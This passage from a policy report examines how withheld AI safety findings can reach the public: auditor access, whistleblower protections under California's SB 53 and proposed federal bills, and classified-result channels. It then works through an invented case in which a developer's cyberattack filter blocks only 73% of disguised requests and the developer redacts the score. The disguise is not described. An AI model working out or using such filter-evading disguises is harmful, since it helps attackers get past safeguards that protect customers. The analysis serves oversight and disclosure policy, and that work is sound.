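| Illinois audit | Enough to check compliance, in principle | Developer hires the auditor | Uncertain | Yearly |
| White House Accord | Uncertain | Developer hires the auditor | No public commitment reported | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| Federally funded research centres (proposed) | Probably full, including classified results | Government | Probably little for classified results | Adds a step before the agency decides |

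Embedded evaluators have the best access and are the fastest, and the research centres are the most independent of developers. None of these arrangements gives anyone the power to read a withheld finding and order the developer to publish it.

### What an employee can report

If the reviewers don't know about a finding, an employee may have to tell them. California's SB 53 bans developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

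The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so a salesperson who sees an alarming email would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The narrower protection also doesn't cover someone who goes to a newspaper. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation, so the evaluator's protection depends largely on the contract. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that these contracts bar retaliation by both the developer and the evaluator's employer.

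A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors as well as employees. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and it doesn't seem to have become law as of early December 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes two related bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

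Classified findings are harder to report. A state can't authorise anyone to give federal secrets to its attorney general's staff, so SB 53 does little to help an engineer who has seen a classified test result. Federal law gives NSA employees a protected route to an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees, but it doesn't protect public disclosure of classified information. An employee's report might therefore reach people who can demand changes while the public learns nothing. That is the right result for a dangerous method, but if an agency classified a finding to avoid embarrassment, the public depends on Congress or the agency to release it.

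### A disputed redaction at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that ran the biological test, also sells a model with a filter that is supposed to block requests for help with cyberattacks. It has told its customers that the filter stops at least 95% of disguised requests. In June 2027 its staff send the filter 400 requests, all using a new disguise, and it stops 292 of them, or 73%. The margin of error is

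1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.044

so the true rate for this disguise is probably between 69% and 77%. The filter has clearly missed its target.

An embedded evaluator puts the result in her report. On 1 July Larkfield redacts the disguise, the score and the fact that the filter failed, and labels all three "security-sensitive". It expects to finish a repair by 15 August.

The evaluator agrees that Larkfield should withhold the disguise, because an attacker could copy it. She objects to withholding the score and the failure, since neither reveals how to beat the filter and customers are relying on a claim that Larkfield now knows is wrong. Larkfield replies that publishing a bad score would encourage attackers to look for a disguise that works. Both arguments are reasonable, and whether to publish depends on roughly how many attacks each choice would cause or prevent.

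Suppose 1,000 people a month already try to beat the filter, and 2% succeed. That makes 30 successes over the six weeks until the repair. If publishing the score attracted another 100 people a month with the same success rate, they would add three successes. But if customers knew about the weakness, they could add their own checks, which might stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

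| Choice until 15 August | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 30 |
| Publish the score | About 17 |
| Warn customers privately | 15 |

Publishing is far better than telling nobody, and a private warning is slightly better than publishing. That small advantage wouldn't last long, because with hundreds of customers informed, somebody would probably leak the score within weeks. The numbers are invented, but a private warning is still better than silence unless customers ignore it or attackers learn more from it than customers do.

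Suppose Larkfield and the evaluator's organisation had agreed in advance on an arbitrator with relevant expertise and the power to decide. She reads the full report and rules on 15 July:

1. Larkfield must warn its customers within two days that the filter is missing its target, and by how much.
2. Larkfield must publish the score and the failure when it finishes the repair, or on 15 August if that comes first.
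3. The disguise stays secret until 90 days after the repair.
4. The evaluator can publish a statement immediately that she disputes a redaction and that it affects her conclusions.

The arbitrator only has to judge what each passage would reveal, not whether Larkfield was worried about attackers or about losing a contract. This avoids the need to prove motive, which makes section 1.7 so hard to enforce. She could still make mistakes. If she releases a score too early, a few more people may attack the filter, but releasing a working disguise could be much worse. The agreement could therefore let her order the release of scores and conclusions, but for methods let her only set or extend expiry dates.

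Without the arbitrator, the dispute would stall inside Larkfield. Under the recommended terms, the evaluator would complain to the senior employee responsible for safety, who at Larkfield is the head of risk assessment, the same person who signs the redactions. The evaluator could then go to the board, which might side with her, but it also has a duty to the company and may not meet before the repair is finished. She could also publish a statement that Larkfield had removed something important, but customers would not know what it was.

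The auditors would be little help. An Illinois auditor might not arrive for months, and could well find that Larkfield had followed its own framework if the framework let it redact security-sensitive material. If Larkfield had joined the White House Accord, its auditor might agree entirely with the evaluator, but Larkfield could keep that view private too unless it had promised to publish it. The research centres would assess models for the government's classified process, but the proposal doesn't give them authority over a company's redactions.

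An employee covered by SB 53 could tell the attorney general that Larkfield was misleading its customers. That would be the strongest option if the misleading claim concerned a catastrophic risk, but lawyers could argue at length over whether a leaky cyberattack filter qualifies. An investigation would probably not finish by 15 August.

FOIA doesn't apply to Larkfield. If the company had given the result to a federal agency, a journalist could request the agency's copy, but the agency might withhold it as confidential business information, and the journalist would then have to sue. A congressional committee could demand the report from Larkfield and publish it within days, but only if somebody told the committee it existed and enough members cared.

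If the NSA had run the same test and classified the score, a cleared employee could challenge the marking and take the case to ISCAP, which would give it priority. A member of the public could also request the result, but if the NSA didn't respond, they would have to wait a year before appealing. An unanswered request made on 1 July 2027 couldn't reach ISCAP until July 2028. ISCAP could then send it back to the NSA for another 13 months, until August 2029, two years after customers needed the warning.

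Larkfield could avoid all this without a new law by providing for an arbitrator in its contract with the evaluators. It might refuse because an outsider could then force it to publish something that helped a competitor. The contract could limit that risk by putting trade secrets outside the arbitrator's power, but the arbitrator would have to decide what counted as a trade secret. Otherwise, Larkfield could withhold findings by labeling them trade secrets.
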